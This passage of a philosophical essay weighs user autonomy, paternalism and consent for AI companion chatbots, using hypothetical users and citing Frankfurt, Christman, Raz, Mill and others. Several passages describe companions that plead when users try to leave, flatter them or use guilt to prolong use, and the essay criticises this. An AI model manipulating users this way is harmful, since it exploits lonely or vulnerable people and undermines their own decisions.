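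In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to move you to act. An unwilling addict wants to take a drug but also wants to refrain. He would rather act on the desire to refrain, but he gives in to the craving. A willing addict is happy to act on his craving. Paula resembles the unwilling addict. She already disapproves of her desire to stay, so another notice would repeat what she knows without giving her the control she lacks. Ingrid approves of her desire, so on Frankfurt's account she acts freely even if she would find it hard to stop.

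But the companion may have produced Ingrid's approval. If it has told her every night for two years that nobody else understands her, she may value the relationship partly because she has come to believe this. Dworkin tried to exclude such cases by requiring "procedural independence", meaning that manipulation or similar influences must not have subverted the person's reflection. To judge whether Ingrid meets this condition, one would need to know what the companion has been telling her as well as what she answers.

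Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) judges whether a desire is autonomous by how it arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, and she can reflect on it rationally and without deceiving herself. Ingrid knows in general how the operator selects replies, but she may never have examined how her own habit developed. She might find that her conversations grew from 20 minutes to two hours after the companion began to say it missed her. If this does not trouble her, perhaps because her friends also learned how to please her, her desire to talk to the companion is her own, but if it dismays her, her autonomy is in doubt. An operator could show users this kind of record, and Ingrid would learn more from it than from another reminder that she is talking to an AI.

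Paula may have welcomed the desire when it began, perhaps after a bereavement, and rejected it only when she began to lose sleep. Christman's test, as he revised it in 2009, is whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after considering its history. Paula does feel alienated from hers, even if she didn't resist it at first.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for options with a man trapped for life in a pit, who has enough food but only trivial choices, such as whether to sleep now or later. The man makes choices all day but is not the author of his life. Ingrid has adequate options, since she has work, friends and other ways to spend an evening. But Raz held that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions"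 without changing the person's options. If her companion pleads with her whenever she tries to leave, the pleading reduces her independence even though she approves of the relationship.

Paula can delete the app, but that option is worth less if the companion pleads with her each time she tries to leave, or if she has nobody else to talk to at one in the morning.

### Informed choice and paternalism

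Ingrid can fairly ask why anyone should protect her from a relationship she values. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought that people should warn him and let him decide. Companion chatbots are more like the risky bridge, since researchers have not established that two hours a day would harm someone like Ingrid. She also knows much better than officials what those hours are worth to her.

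The objection to paternalism holds even if Ingrid sometimes judges badly. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his apartment even if a decorator might do it better. People reasonably care more about making their own decisions in love or friendship.

Mill made exceptions for children and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. Paula may be in such a state at one in the morning, but the exception would not justify overriding Ingrid's settled choice, because she is not in that state when she plans her week over breakfast.

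Paternalism is a strong objection to a compulsory two-hour limit but a weak one to a rule that a companion chatbot must accept a user's goodbye, because the user could still talk all night if she wanted to.

An appeal to Ingrid's choice is also weaker if the operator helped create her preference. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to a man whom demons make crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. He argued that producers who create a want cannot justify their goods by saying that the goods satisfy it. By the same reasoning, an operator could not justify a companion's constant reassurance by saying that Ingrid has come to need it.

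Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people acquire nearly all their wants from others, including the desire for music and literature, and that this does not make those wants unimportant. He was right that the origin of a desire proves little by itself. But unlike an ordinary advertisement, a companion chatbot can create a want and satisfy it in the same conversation, while adapting to the user's replies.

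There is little evidence that companions change what people want. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users had a stronger wish for company, but this was no longer detectable after three weeks. Ingrid could learn something about her preference by spending a month with notifications off and a companion that never pleads or flatters. If she still valued the relationship, she would have a better reason to consider the preference her own.

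### When the alternative is nothing at all

In a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn asked whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI "when for many the alternative is nothing at all". They worry about both loneliness and the product's appeal, describing AI as superior and submissive, able to draw on all human charm while asking for nothing in return. They also report that people who want an AI to care about them use language that elicits caring replies, which creates an echo chamber of affection. A California Legislature bill analysis quotes the article at length.

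A lack of alternatives does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient can consent to the only operation that might save her life, and a lonely man can decide that talking to a companion chatbot is better than spending another evening in silence. Dismissing his decision because he is lonely would take away one of the few choices he has.

A lonely user's isolation gives the operator more power over him. A companion's hint that it might leave has more force for someone with nobody else to call. His consent to the relationship does not cover everything the companion later does to prolong it. Similarly, a surgeon who used a patient's desperation to sell her unnecessary extras would wrong her even if she had validly agreed to the operation.

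On Raz's account, a person with too few options lacks autonomy even if he chooses sensibly among them. Taking away his companion chatbot would leave him with even fewer options unless he gained something in its place. He would be better off with more opportunities for human company and a chatbot that does not exploit his lack of it, but a notice that he is talking to an AI provides neither.

### Limits people set for themselves

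Reminders most plausibly support autonomy when the user has asked for them. Dworkin used the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. When they refused to untie him, they restricted his freedom of movement but respected his decision about how to live. Paula could similarly decide in the afternoon that her companion should stop talking to her at eleven that night.

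Paula's afternoon decision seems to deserve more weight than her wish at midnight, though this is not obvious. She made the decision with the next day in mind and before the companion could plead with her, and she agrees with it again in the morning. But "The Intimate Contest for Self-Command" (1980), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes people who behave as if they had two selves, one that wants clean lungs and another that wants a cigarette. Outsiders cannot simply assume that the more sensible self is the real one.

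Those considerations would matter less if Paula received terrible news at half past ten. A good limit should allow an exception for a new reason like this, but not for the craving she predicted when she set it. Software may have trouble telling the two apart, so she could decide in advance which exceptions to allow.

Paula would also need someone reliable to enforce the limit. Odysseus's sailors gained nothing from untying him, but the companion's operator may earn more if it lets Paula override her limit. A phone setting that the operator cannot change might be safer.

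The reminder itself should not manipulate Paula. Her companion could say that it will be disappointed if she stays up, and the guilt might even get her to bed. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms a person by interfering with how she decides, even when it is well meant and leads her to her own goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who manipulates a friend into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. This may be justified on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Paula's companion can easily avoid manipulation by reminding her that she asked to stop at eleven because she starts work at seven.

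### Why children differ

The case for leaving informed adults alone depends on their ability to reflect on their desires and judge them by reasonably settled values. Children develop this ability gradually, so a child's agreement carries less weight than Ingrid's, even if both have read the same notice.

Children are also still forming the values by which they will later judge their choices. A companion that always agrees and is always available could teach a 12-year-old to expect the same from her friends. If she endorsed the relationship at 20, she might be using a standard she had learned from the companion. Christman's test is hard to apply to her because she had few settled values when her desire for the companion began.

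The objection to paternalism is much weaker for young children, since parents already decide their bedtimes. Parents may also have to influence a small child without explaining every reason, because she can't yet understand them. This doesn't excuse operators who use guilt to keep her online, because they are not acting for her benefit.

Default limits suit children better than self-imposed ones because they don't depend on a child's foresight. But a 17-year-old may be nearly as capable as Ingrid of deciding how to spend her evenings, so a fixed age limit will override some choices that deserve respect. Parents could give older teenagers a growing say in their own limits, so that the teenagers get some practice before the legal protections end at 18.
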